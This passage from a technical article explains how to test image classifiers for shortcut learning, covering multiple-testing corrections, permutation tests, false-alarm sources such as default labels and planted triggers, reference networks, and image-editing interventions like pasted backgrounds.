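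For a large number of clusters, controlling the false discovery rate is often more practical. This is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged clusters. A tester who plans to inspect every flagged cluster may accept one false lead in twenty, whereas Bonferroni tries to avoid even a single one. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *UNMASK* also uses:

1. Choose an acceptable rate q, such as 0.05.
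2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the i-th p-value with q × i / m.
4. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and flag that cluster and all those before it.

With five clusters and q = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The water scenes, forests and streets have p-values below their thresholds. The plain backgrounds come fourth with a p-value of 0.041, above their threshold of 0.04, so the procedure flags the same three clusters as Bonferroni.

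That last result depends on the choice of baseline. Each cluster is part of the baseline it is compared with, which makes the test slightly too cautious. Comparing the cluster with the other clusters instead divides its χ² by 1 − n_c / N. For the plain backgrounds, this raises χ² from 4.2 to 4.6 and lowers the p-value to 0.031, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag them. A tester should give little weight to a cluster this close to the threshold.

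The standard guarantee for the procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together. Tests on clusters from the same table don't quite satisfy this, because an excess of a label in one cluster means a shortage elsewhere. The effect is usually small when there are many clusters of similar size, but it can matter when one cluster contains much of the probe set.

### Small clusters and many labels

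The p-values for χ² are approximations that become unreliable when the expected counts are small. McHugh gives the common rule that at least 80% of the cells should have an expected count of 5 or more, and none should be below 1.

Getting an expected count of 5 in every cell takes many inputs when the classifier has many labels. With ten equally common labels, each cluster needs 50 inputs. With 1,000, each cluster needs 5,000, or 150,000 in total for 30 clusters. Labels are rarely equally common, and reaching an expected count of 5 for the rarest ones would take even more inputs.

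The tester can combine the rare labels into a single column called "other", but should choose them by their overall frequency before looking at the clusters. Combining labels can hide a shortcut if the classifier gives one of the rare labels to a whole group of pictures.

Another option is to calculate the probability exactly. Suppose a classifier gives the label "canoe" to 0.1% of all probe inputs but to 12 of the 200 in one cluster. The expected count is only 0.2, far too small for the χ² approximation. The binomial formula gives the probability of 12 or more such labels as about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. With 1,000 labels and 30 clusters, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so this result would still be significant. For two-by-two tables, Fisher's exact test does a similar calculation without treating the baseline as known.

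A small cluster can therefore provide strong evidence if the label is rare, but more inputs are needed if it is common. If the baseline rate of "waterbird" is 40% and the threshold is 0.01, a cluster of six inputs all labeled "waterbird" is enough, since 0.4⁶ is about 0.004. For "landbird", which has a baseline rate of 60%, the cluster needs ten inputs, all with that label.

Most real departures are less extreme. To find out how large a cluster has to be, let p₀ be a label's baseline share and p₁ its true share in the cluster. The required number of inputs is approximately

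n = [ (a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where a depends on the significance threshold and b on the desired chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, b is 0.84. The table uses a baseline of 40% and Bonferroni corrections for 5 clusters (a = 2.58) and 100 clusters (a = 3.48).

| True "waterbird" share in the cluster | Inputs needed, 5 clusters | Inputs needed, 100 clusters |
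|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 280 | about 450 |
| 60% | about 70 | about 110 |
| 80% | about 16 | about 26 |

Correcting for twenty times as many clusters increases the required size by only about 60%, but halving the difference in shares roughly quadruples it. With 100 clusters of equal size, a probe set of 10,000 inputs would have a good chance of detecting a cluster with a 60% share, but would probably miss one with a 50% share.

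### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids the χ² approximation by creating the chance results directly. It keeps the clusters fixed and repeatedly shuffles the labels among the inputs:

1. Calculate χ² for each cluster in the real table, comparing the cluster with the other clusters.
2. Shuffle the labels among all N inputs. The cluster sizes and the total for each label stay the same.
3. Recalculate χ² for every cluster and record the largest value.
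4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times, for example 9,999 times.
5. For each real cluster, let b be the number of shuffles whose largest value was at least as large as that cluster's χ². Its p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Comparing each cluster with the largest value in every shuffle corrects for the number of clusters, so the tester doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. It also accounts for the dependence between clusters, since an excess in one forces a shortage elsewhere. To test the whole table, the tester can instead record the total χ² or the mutual information in each shuffle.

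The added 1 in the formula prevents p-values of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that many programs use b / m, which gives zero if no shuffle matches the real result. In their example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero and remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the formula with the added 1 is exact. It also gives an equivalent method, which includes the original arrangement as one of the shuffles.

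The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 shuffles, the minimum is 0.001. If the tester calculated a separate permutation p-value for each of 100 clusters and then applied Bonferroni, the threshold would be 0.0005 and no cluster could be significant. The tester would need at least 1,999 shuffles.

The test assumes that the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every way of assigning them to the inputs is equally likely. This assumption can fail for several reasons.

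Near-duplicate inputs can make the evidence for concentration look stronger than it is. Suppose a cluster contains 150 frames from three videos of harbours, and the classifier labels them all "waterbird". If each video tends to get a single label and 40% of videos get "waterbird", there is a 0.4³, or 6.4%, chance that all three would get it. Shuffling the labels of individual frames would almost never put 150 "waterbird" labels in one cluster, so the evidence would look overwhelming even though it comes from only three videos.

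Mixing sources can cause a similar problem, since labels may concentrate in a cluster only because most of its pictures came from one website. Shuffling the labels separately within each source controls for this, as long as each source has pictures in several clusters.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which is about spurious correlations in the stored experience of AI agents, describes a related check. The check measures the mutual information between two variables while holding a suspected common cause fixed, and tests the result with 1,000 permutations. If an association is significant at first but disappears in this test, the common cause may explain it. In the clustering test, the suspected common cause could be the source of each picture.

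Shuffling also gives misleading results if the clusters come from the classifier's own embeddings, because the labels then tend to follow the clusters even without a shortcut. The tester then needs a reference network to estimate how much concentration to expect without the shortcut.

### Earlier tests on single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) used a similar test in *Competency Problems* to look for spurious correlations in text datasets. They argued that no single word should reveal the answer in a task that requires understanding language. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative film review, for instance after "not". Their null hypothesis is therefore that all labels are equally likely given any single word.

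They applied it to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a word that occurs n times and has a share p̂ of its occurrences under one label, they calculated

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

with p₀ = 1/3. They used a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words. At that threshold, a word that occurs 100 times needs a share of about 57% to be significant, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

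The test found many more words than earlier methods that ranked words only by how strongly they were associated with a label. Some were common words with only a slight imbalance, such as "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues also showed mathematically that even a small bias in how people create a dataset eventually becomes significant as the dataset grows. For example, if people discard 10% of the examples that pair a word with one of two labels, the other label's share for that word rises from 50% to about 53%. This would be hard to detect in 100 examples but clear in 10,000.

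The baseline hypothesis is probably never exactly true of a real classifier, so with a large enough probe set, nearly every cluster would be statistically significant.

Equal shares suited SNLI because its labels are balanced. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the definition can be extended from uniform labels to labels independent of the word, which corresponds to the baseline hypothesis. He also shows that a feature can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the positive restaurant reviews and half of the negative ones use negated phrases. Then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, although removing the negation from "wasn't delicious" reverses the meaning. In the clustering test, a feature could similarly push some pictures in a cluster towards "waterbird" and others towards "landbird", leaving the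 overall shares at the baseline.

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether trained classifiers had learned these correlations, in an experiment closer to the clustering test. They gave each classifier single words instead of real sentence pairs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it in the training data with the 50 least associated. The label's average probability was higher for the first group by 14.7 percentage points for "entailment", 12.5 for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". For a classifier trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points.

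These results suggest that features of a nearly meaningless input can shift a classifier's output toward the label they correlate with in its training data. But the researchers chose the words using that training data, and they caution that a classifier may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

Research on detecting changes in a classifier's input suggests how much more sensitive a test can be when it uses probabilities. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered sets of test images in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class, and then compared the classifier's outputs on the original and altered sets.

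One method applied the chi-squared test to the predicted labels. Another applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probability of each label, with a Bonferroni correction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, at any value, between the shares of inputs in the two sets whose probability is at or below that value. The table gives the average proportion of changes that each method detected.

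| Altered images | Predicted labels | Label probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 22% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 79% |

Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether a classifier in use was still receiving the kind of images it was built for. Their method first records the classifier's confidence in its chosen label on a large set of ordinary images. It then compares new batches with this record. For a batch of m images and a false alarm rate α, the result is significant if the statistic exceeds about

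√( −ln(α / 2) / (2m) )

With α = 0.01, this is 0.16 for 100 images and 0.05 for 1,000. Sun and Lampert tested the method on five networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With batches of 1,000 images, it detected every change they tried, including video frames and animals that were not among the classes.

They also tried a chi-squared test that compared the predicted labels in each batch with their usual frequencies. It produced far too many false alarms, probably because the expected counts were too small. Even their largest batches had only about one image per class on average. The chi-squared approximation would have the same problem on small clusters from an ImageNet classifier.

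Their method can't test for label concentration without changes, because it uses the confidence in whichever label the classifier chose. A cluster of lakes confidently labelled "waterbird" could therefore look the same as a cluster of forests confidently labelled "landbird". Testing the probability of one particular label avoids this problem.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also responds to a lack of variety. Sun and Lampert's method raised an alarm when a batch consisted of copies of a single image, even one of the usual kind. Clusters contain similar pictures by design, so their probabilities may vary less than those in the whole probe set even if the average is the same. A significant result could therefore mean only that the pictures are alike. A more direct test for a shortcut is to compare the average probability of "waterbird" in each cluster with the average in the others. The difference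 also serves as an effect size.

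## False alarms and missed shortcuts

A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation for a label being unusually common in a cluster, but it doesn't identify the cause. The classifier may have learned a shortcut, or it may be giving its default label, responding to something that really looks like one of its classes, or recognising a bird that the screeners overlooked.

### Default classes

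Some networks give the same label to almost anything unfamiliar. Dai's cat-and-dog network labelled every image of random noise "cat", and a second network, trained on planes and dogs, labelled 99.7% of the noise "plane". Such a network would therefore give nearly all the pictures in a noise-like cluster the same label, whether or not it had learned a shortcut.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They consider the best output a network could give if it had to give the same one for every input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of each label in the training data. On eight datasets, the networks' outputs moved closer to this constant output as the inputs became less like the training data.

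Each layer of a classifier adds constants to its weighted sums. Training makes the weights respond mainly to the directions in which training inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer and the constants make up more of the result. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output from the constants alone closely matched each label's share of the training data. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, so a classifier that behaved this way would label very unfamiliar pictures "landbird".

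Dai ruled out the final layer's constants as the reason one network labelled noise "bird", but constants from earlier layers could still be responsible, because they reach the final layer as part of the embedding. However, CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so the theory predicts nearly equal probabilities for noise and doesn't explain why the probability of "bird" is the highest.

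Kang and colleagues tested unusual versions of the original tasks, such as sketches of ImageNet objects and rotated digits, so their results may not carry over fully to unrelated pictures. A tester can look for a default label by recording how the classifier labels noise and blank grey images. If a cluster has an excess of a different label, this default cannot explain the excess. If the excess is of the default label, unusually short embeddings in the cluster would support the default explanation. High confidence would not rule out that explanation, since the surgical classifier described earlier was very confident in its apparent default label.

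### Unequal training classes

If one class has more training images, the classifier tends to favour that class for all inputs. Comparing clusters with the baseline removes most, but not all, of this effect.

Suppose a classifier's score for "waterbird" minus its score for "landbird" averages zero in both the kitchen and street clusters. This difference follows a bell curve in each cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for kitchens and 2 for streets, so half the pictures in each cluster get each label. Class sizes like those in Waterbirds would lower every difference by 1.2. The share labelled "waterbird" would then fall to about 1% in the kitchens but only to 27% in the streets, although the average difference would still be the same in both clusters.

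If the classifier returns probabilities, the tester can undo the shift toward the larger classes. They divide each label's probability by that label's share of the training data, rescale the results to add up to 1 and assign the labels again. In Waterbirds, a "waterbird" probability of 35% becomes 64%, so the label changes from "landbird" to "waterbird". Concentration that disappears after this correction depended on the class sizes. The correction is unsuitable if the developer already compensated for unequal classes during training. A tester who doesn't know the training shares but can see inside the network can estimate them roughly from the output that the constants alone produce.

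### Resemblance to a class

The horses that Dai's cat-and-dog network labelled "dog" probably got that label because they resemble dogs. The same is probably true of deer, even though the network labelled 59.1% of them "cat". Across the eight unrelated classes, counted equally, it labelled about 73% of pictures "cat" and 27% "dog", so deer were labelled "dog" more often than average, at 41%. The clustering test would flag both animals.

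The plane-and-dog network labelled 95.1% of ships "plane", but it also gave that label to 88.8% of cars and 86.0% of trucks. This suggests that much of the effect comes from a resemblance between machines, rather than from a shortcut based on the blue backgrounds that ships and planes often share.

A cluster can be almost pure because its inputs show something that resembles one of the classifier's classes but has no label of its own. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested methods for rejecting pictures outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best method overall wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with the class "sea lion", and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with "bagel". Another network, whose classes included "fur seal", labelled 92% of the seals correctly. So the pictures contain enough information to tell the animals apart,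 but a classifier trained without that class is unlikely to learn the difference.

A core feature can also have an effect outside its usual setting. *EX-RAY*, a 2021 paper on planted triggers by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes a small patch with the eyes and beak of a junco, a kind of songbird. Adding it to a corner of hummingbird pictures made an ordinary ImageNet network label 78% of them "junco". Kang and colleagues found that a network trained to estimate people's ages gave higher ages when they added a certain kind of noise to the photographs. They suggest the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

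To decide whether a cluster reflects resemblance, the tester has to compare the features its pictures have in common with the core features of the class. Stripes are arguably a core feature of zebras, so a classifier that labels striped curtains "zebra" makes an error without using a spurious feature. If the pictures in a cluster share both a possible core feature and a possible shortcut, as pictures of white boats on water do, only experiments that change one at a time can separate their effects.

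### Classes left in the probe set

Sets of supposedly unrelated pictures often contain examples of the classifier's classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of several collections that researchers had used as unrelated to ImageNet. The table gives the share of pictures in each collection that contained an ImageNet class, leaving out unclear cases.

| Collection | Pictures with an ImageNet class |
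|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole Places category overlapped with an ImageNet class, as hayfields did with "hay". In other cases, the object was incidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

Careful people also make mistakes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) rechecked 474 ImageNet pictures that earlier annotators had marked as showing none of the 1,000 classes. They used reverse image searches, descriptions from an AI model and comparison pictures. They found one of the classes in 41.6% of the pictures and could not settle another 15.2%. The rate is probably lower for ordinary photographs, because these pictures came from ImageNet, where each had originally received one of the labels.

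A few overlooked birds would do little harm if they were scattered over the whole probe set, but waterbirds are usually on water, so they are likely to end up in the same cluster. Suppose a classifier with no shortcut labels 40% of birdless pictures "waterbird", whatever the scene. Screeners overlook 50 ducks in a set of 1,000 pictures, all in the 200 water scenes, and the classifier labels all 50 "waterbird". It then gives that label to 55% of the water cluster and 40% of the other pictures. The p-value for this difference is about 0.0001, although the ducks make up only 5% of the set.

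A better classifier may be more prone to this kind of false alarm. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a strong network confidently labelled a picture of an empty desert road "pole" because of a pole beside the road, while a weaker network did not assign any class with high confidence.

When rechecking a flagged cluster, the tester should also recheck a comparison sample from other clusters. Screeners can't remember 1,000 classes, so Bitterwolf and colleagues showed the five that a network ranked most likely for each picture. In the clustering test, these suggestions should come from a network other than the one being tested, so that the screeners don't learn the labels under study.

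### File formats and cameras

The pictures in a cluster may all come from one camera or have the same level of compression, even if the scene is the most visible feature they share. Ramos and colleagues compared each photograph with its ten nearest neighbours in several encoders and counted how many neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not). With CLIP, 70.0% did, compared with at most 58.3% for encoders trained without captions. Even with 95% of each picture hidden, simple classifiers could predict the camera's manufacturer from the embeddings better than chance.

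Image quality can mislead the tester in two ways. If the classifier has learned that waterbird pictures are usually heavily compressed, compression is a real shortcut, but the tester may wrongly identify water as the shortcut. If the classifier has learned no such association, blurred or compressed pictures may still receive the default label because they activate few of its features, and the tester may mistake this for a shortcut.

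One check is to list the source, camera and file type of the pictures in each cluster. Another is to resave every probe input at a random compression level, so that the new compression does not depend on the scene, though traces of the original processing may survive. Ramos and colleagues photographed each of 730 objects or scenes with two types of camera, which allows a cleaner comparison. If the classifier gives both photographs in each pair the same label, the camera is unlikely to be the cause.

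### Planted triggers

Someone who controls a network's training can plant a trigger, a pattern that makes the network give one chosen label to any picture containing it. The network otherwise behaves normally. A planted trigger fits the definition of a shortcut, but it can also affect the labels of pictures that don't contain it.

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, tested networks with increasingly strong noise. In a small example with four classes, the noise had little effect on a clean network's scores, but in a network with a planted trigger it moved pictures from the other classes towards the trigger's label.

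They then measured how often various networks labeled pure noise with more than 95% confidence. For one design trained on CIFAR-10, the share was 18.9% without a trigger and between 93.6% and 99.9% with one. The gap was smaller for a network with 100 classes, where the share was 0.3% without a trigger and only 43.6% with one of the three triggers they planted. They had also chosen noise strengths at which networks with and without triggers differed greatly, so a tester who did not know the right strength might see a smaller gap.

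In the clustering test, grainy night photographs or pictures of gravel might therefore form a cluster with an excess of the trigger's label. The tester would then suspect grain or gravel, although none of the pictures contain the trigger. The label a network gives to noise is not enough to identify this problem, since Dai's networks had no planted trigger and also gave nearly all noise images one label. In Erichson and colleagues' results, the warning sign is unusually high confidence on noise images compared with a clean network of the same design.

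### How the test misses a shortcut

The test misses a shortcut that is absent or rare in the probe set, so a negative result applies only to features that are reasonably common there.

The clustering may also split the pictures that share the feature across several clusters. In the invented example, the classifier labelled 85% of the 200 water scenes and about 29% of the other pictures "waterbird". If a different clustering produced four groups of 250, with 80 water scenes in one and 40 in each of the others, the classifier would label about 47% of the first group "waterbird", compared with a baseline of 40%. The p-value for that group would be about 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for four clusters.

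An embedding can represent a feature without grouping pictures by it. In one of Ramos and colleagues' encoders, only 53.1% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, and a map of the embeddings showed the two types evenly mixed. A useful supplement to clustering is to train a simple model to predict the classifier's labels from the independent encoder's embeddings, then test it on new probe inputs. This model can use a feature that is spread over many clusters, but it does not identify the feature.

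Some shortcuts work only together with core features. The simple model from the section on probe inputs can include this effect through an extra term:

score = c + 2βs + κcs + log(η / (1 − η))

Here c is the contribution of the core features, s is the amount of the spurious feature and κ is the strength of their joint effect. Without a bird, c is zero, so the extra term disappears however large κ is, and adding more birdless pictures would not help. Liu and colleagues describe a related problem with planted triggers that consist of two people appearing together. Two existing scanners could not detect these triggers, because searching for triggers that large would have made them flag too many clean networks.

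Finally, a shortcut may favour a label that is already common. If the baseline share of "landbird" is 95%, a cluster's share can exceed it by at most five percentage points. Even if the classifier labels every picture in the cluster "landbird", the cluster needs at least 90 pictures to reach a p-value below 0.01. At a baseline of 99%, it needs at least 459. The classifier's probabilities are more useful than its labels here, because the probability of "landbird" can keep rising after the label has stopped changing.

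### Reference networks

The tester runs the same test on the classifier and a reference network, using the same probe inputs and clusters. The clusters should come from an independent encoder, so that each cluster contains the same pictures for every network. Because the networks may have different baselines, the tester compares how far each label's share in a cluster exceeds its baseline for each network.

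The figures in this table are invented. They give the excess of "waterbird" labels among the water scenes, in percentage points.

| Network | What differs from the classifier | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | | 45 |
| New seeds | starting weights and order of training images | 40 to 48 |
| Equal class sizes | number of training images per class | 38 to 46 |
| Balanced backgrounds | link between bird and background | 5 to 12 |
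| Untrained | no training | −6 to 7 |

Retraining the classifier with a new seed shows whether the result is an accident of one training run. It usually can't distinguish a shortcut from a default or a resemblance, because networks trained on the same data tend to share all three. For example, the "bird" default persisted in Dai's retrained networks. If the excess disappears with a new seed, the original classifier may still have a shortcut, but training on the same data doesn't always produce it.

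Equalising the class sizes isolates the effect of unequal classes. Balancing the backgrounds within each class is the most informative comparison because it isolates the spurious correlation. In the table, this balancing reduces the excess from 45 points to between 5 and 12, so the link between birds and backgrounds explains most of the excess. The rest must have another cause, perhaps boats that look like swans.

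Balancing the backgrounds requires labelled training images and a suspected feature, so it can only check an existing finding. It may also shrink the training set. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so discarding images until all four groups are equal would leave only 224 of 4,795. A network trained on so few images would differ from the original in many other ways, so the fair comparison is with a network trained on 224 images that keep the original correlation.

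Untrained networks show how much concentration the network design, the input processing and the clusters produce without learning. A single untrained network is a poor reference because it may give nearly all the pictures the same label and so show no concentration. Francazi and colleagues found that this imbalance can grow with greater depth, with input values that are not centred on zero, and with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The tester should therefore use many untrained networks and adjust the constants in each one's final layer until its overall label shares match the classifier's baseline.

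One can also keep the trained feature extractor and replace only the final layer with random weights. This helps when the clusters come from the classifier's own embeddings, because it measures how concentrated arbitrary labels would be in those clusters. Francazi and colleagues found one-sided guesses in this case too, so the same adjustment is necessary. The comparison can be too strict, because a network that represents water strongly may separate water scenes even with random final weights. But random weights should favour "landbird" in those scenes about as often as "waterbird".

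Someone who has only the finished classifier cannot retrain it, but they can compare it with public networks that have the same labels. If those networks were trained on the same data, agreement is weak evidence.

### How many flagged clusters are real

Even a test that detects most shortcuts can produce mainly false alarms if shortcuts are rare. Let π be the share of clusters that reflect a shortcut, d the chance that the test flags such a cluster, and f the chance that it flags any other cluster. The share of flagged clusters that reflect a shortcut is

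πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The following figures are assumptions, because no study has measured them for the clustering test. Suppose 5 of 100 clusters reflect a shortcut and the test flags 4 of those 5 (80%). The share of flagged clusters that reflect a shortcut then depends on how many of the other 95 the test flags.

| Chance of flagging another cluster (f) | False alarms | Flagged clusters that reflect a shortcut |
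|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 81% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 46% |
| 20% | 19 | 17% |
| 40% | 38 | 10% |

The first row might apply if chance were the only cause of false alarms, but defaults, resemblance and overlooked class objects make a higher rate plausible. Collecting more probe inputs would not solve this, because these causes produce real departures from the baseline. A larger set would make those departures easier to detect too, so f could rise along with d.

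The closest measured rates come from searches for planted triggers. Liu and colleagues report that in one round of a competition, up to 40% of 552 clean networks had natural features hard to distinguish from planted triggers. One scanner flagged more than 400 of the 552 when the search allowed the largest triggers. These rates are per network, so they cannot replace f, but they suggest that the lower rows of the table are plausible.

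Liu and colleagues reduced the false alarms with a second check. For each suspected trigger, they compared the features it activated with those that normally distinguish the two classes involved. They treated the trigger as natural if the two sets overlapped strongly. The check removed 78–100% of one scanner's false alarms but increased the number of missed triggers by 0–30%.

Reference networks could help the clustering test in a similar way. In the row with a 20% false-alarm rate, if the comparisons removed three quarters of the false alarms and one tenth of the real findings, the share of flagged clusters that reflect a shortcut would rise from 17% to 43%. The tester would then have to investigate between two and three clusters for each real shortcut, instead of nearly six.

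## From a flagged cluster to a confirmed shortcut

A flagged cluster is only a reason to investigate. The tester next has to name the feature its pictures share, check that name on new pictures, and change the feature in pictures that do show the classes. They also have to decide whether the feature is part of what defines the label. Many flagged clusters will turn out not to reveal shortcuts, because pictures can also share a label when the classifier uses it as a default, when they resemble the class, or when they contain an object of that class that was overlooked.

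### Naming the shared feature

The simplest way to name a cluster is to look at its pictures. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, did this for a classifier that sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant. They clustered lesion images together with heatmaps of the classifier's predictions, and got four clusters. Two grouped lesions by appearance, one containing dark lesions and the other heavily textured ones. The third contained mostly pictures with a black frame, which some imaging devices leave around the edge. The fourth contained light-coloured lesions, often with a ruler in view. Frames and rulers became the two suspected shortcuts, although the fourth cluster also had pictures with a single hair or blue markings, so "ruler" was only one of its possible names.

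A feature that stands out in the flagged cluster may be just as common elsewhere, so it helps to compare the cluster's pictures with some from other clusters. Pictures that the classifier labelled differently from most of the cluster can also help in naming the feature. In the invented example, the classifier labelled 170 of the 200 water scenes "waterbird" and the other 30 "landbird". If most of those 30 showed indoor pools, "open water" would be a better name than "water".

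To avoid relying on an impression, the tester can use software to caption every probe input in a sentence, then compare how often each word appears inside and outside the cluster. If "water" appeared in 95% of the captions in cluster A and 3% of the others, and "boat" in 40% and 1%, both would be candidates. But captions rarely mention compression or a faint watermark, so this method favours features that people would notice anyway.

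### Checking the name on new pictures

A cluster's name implies a prediction about how the classifier will label new pictures. To test it, the tester can collect new birdless photographs without using the clusters, some that fit the name and some that don't, and compare their labels. This also gives a fairer estimate of the label share, because the tester picked the original cluster for its extreme share, which may have been partly due to luck.

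The new pictures should separate the features that occurred together in the cluster. Suppose the water scenes also had a flat horizon. The tester collects 100 photographs of each combination of water and horizon type and records what share the classifier labels "waterbird" (these figures are invented too).

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon visible | 84% | 31% |
| No horizon | 79% | 28% |

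Water raises the share by about 50 percentage points with or without a horizon, while a horizon makes little difference. If the horizon had changed the share and water had not, the right name would have been "horizon".

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated the cycle of naming and checking. Their language-model agent looks at the images that score highest for a class, edits and generates others, and proposes an attribute that the classifier relies on. A second copy of the language model then describes new images with and without the attribute, and an image generator creates them from the descriptions. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent revises its explanation. In one case, it first concluded that a classifier relied on "educational settings" to recognise teddy bears.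 The highest-scoring new images showed children interacting with the bears, so the agent revised this to "child interaction". Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

The agent's method complements the clustering test because its test images all contain the object. Li and colleagues evaluated the method on 130 artificial classifiers with known dependencies. A bird classifier of this kind might lower its score for any bird that is not on a beach, but it returns a low random score for any image without a bird. The clustering test would miss the planted dependency in all 130 classifiers, because images without the target object never activate it.

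### Why an intervention supports a causal claim

Even a clear result on new photographs is a correlation. Pictures with water may differ from pictures without it in ways that nobody thought to separate, such as haze or the type of lens. An intervention avoids this by comparing a picture with an altered copy of itself. If f(x) is the classifier's probability of "waterbird" for picture x, and x′ is the same picture with water added, the effect of adding water is

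average of f(x′) − f(x)

over many pictures. A finished classifier is a fixed calculation, so two inputs can get different outputs only if something in the inputs differs. In a drug trial, no patient can both take the drug and not take it, so researchers have to compare groups of different people. The tester can run the classifier on both versions of every picture. The remaining uncertainty is whether the edit changed only the water.

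The test pictures should now show the classes the classifier was trained to recognize. Adding water to a photograph of a kitchen would support the name given to the cluster, but it would not show how water affects the way the classifier labels birds.

### Frames and rulers on skin lesions

Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested their two suspected shortcuts, black frames and rulers, by inserting them into lesion images. They didn't remove existing ones because that would mean inventing the skin behind them. Every image got the same black frame, while the rulers varied in size, angle and position. For comparison, they also inserted red circles, which do not occur in the data. The table shows how much each addition changed the classifier's output, in percentage points, on a sample of 884 lesions.

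| Added feature | Average change, malignant | Average change, benign | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.8 | 32.0 | 63.7 |
| Ruler | 2.2 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 2.3 | 1.5 | 15.5 |

Adding a frame raised the number of benign lesions that the classifier called malignant from 31 to 228. The ruler had no more effect on average than the red circle, so only the frame was confirmed as a shortcut. Both the frame and the ruler had been obvious in their clusters, so a visible shared feature is weak evidence of what a classifier uses.

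The evidence about frames is strong but incomplete. A red circle covers far fewer pixels than a frame, so it is a weak control for the effect of altering a large part of the picture. A grey or white frame of the same size would have shown whether the classifier responds to black frames in particular. The red circles also changed the classifier's label from benign to malignant for about 1.5% of the images, perhaps because they resemble the dots and blobs that doctors look for in malignant lesions.

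### Changes that an edit makes by accident

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that a counterfactual, an input altered to change a classifier's prediction, ideally modify only one concept. Editing software often changes more than one. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an existing method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it made their faces look older. Older men in the data more often had beards, so the method had learned a spurious correlation between age and beards. A tester who used these pictures to measure the effect of age would also be measuring the effect of beards.

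Cutting and pasting also has side effects, including rough outlines, mismatched lighting and objects at the wrong scale. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for these in a way that a tester can copy. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted each onto two backgrounds, one from another picture of the same class and one from a picture of a random class. Both versions are cut and pasted, so comparing the classifier's results on them isolates the effect of the background's class.

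One network trained on ImageNet was 96.2% accurate on the original pictures, 82.3% on objects with a new background from the same class, and 76.3% on objects with a random background. The same-class background is the control. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points with it, so only 6 of the roughly 20 points lost with a random background were due to the change of class. Without the control, a tester would have blamed the background for all 20. Across all the networks tested, the loss due to the change of class ranged from 6 to 22 points.

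Backgrounds should also be chosen at random. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier output the background's class. A tester who searches for such a background will usually find one, even if the suspected feature matters little.

A series of edits of increasing strength gives better evidence than a single edit, because errors from pasting should not grow with the strength of the feature. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They used the final-layer weights of ten classifiers to rank each pairing by how different the pasted object's class was from the background's original class. From the most similar to the most different pairings, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points in each of 35 networks. The decline remained after they accounted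 for the object's size and position and for visible breaks along its edge. However, on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with signs of people, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. In the bird example, the tester could vary how much of the background is water and check whether the probability of "waterbird" rises with it.

### Pasting landbirds onto water

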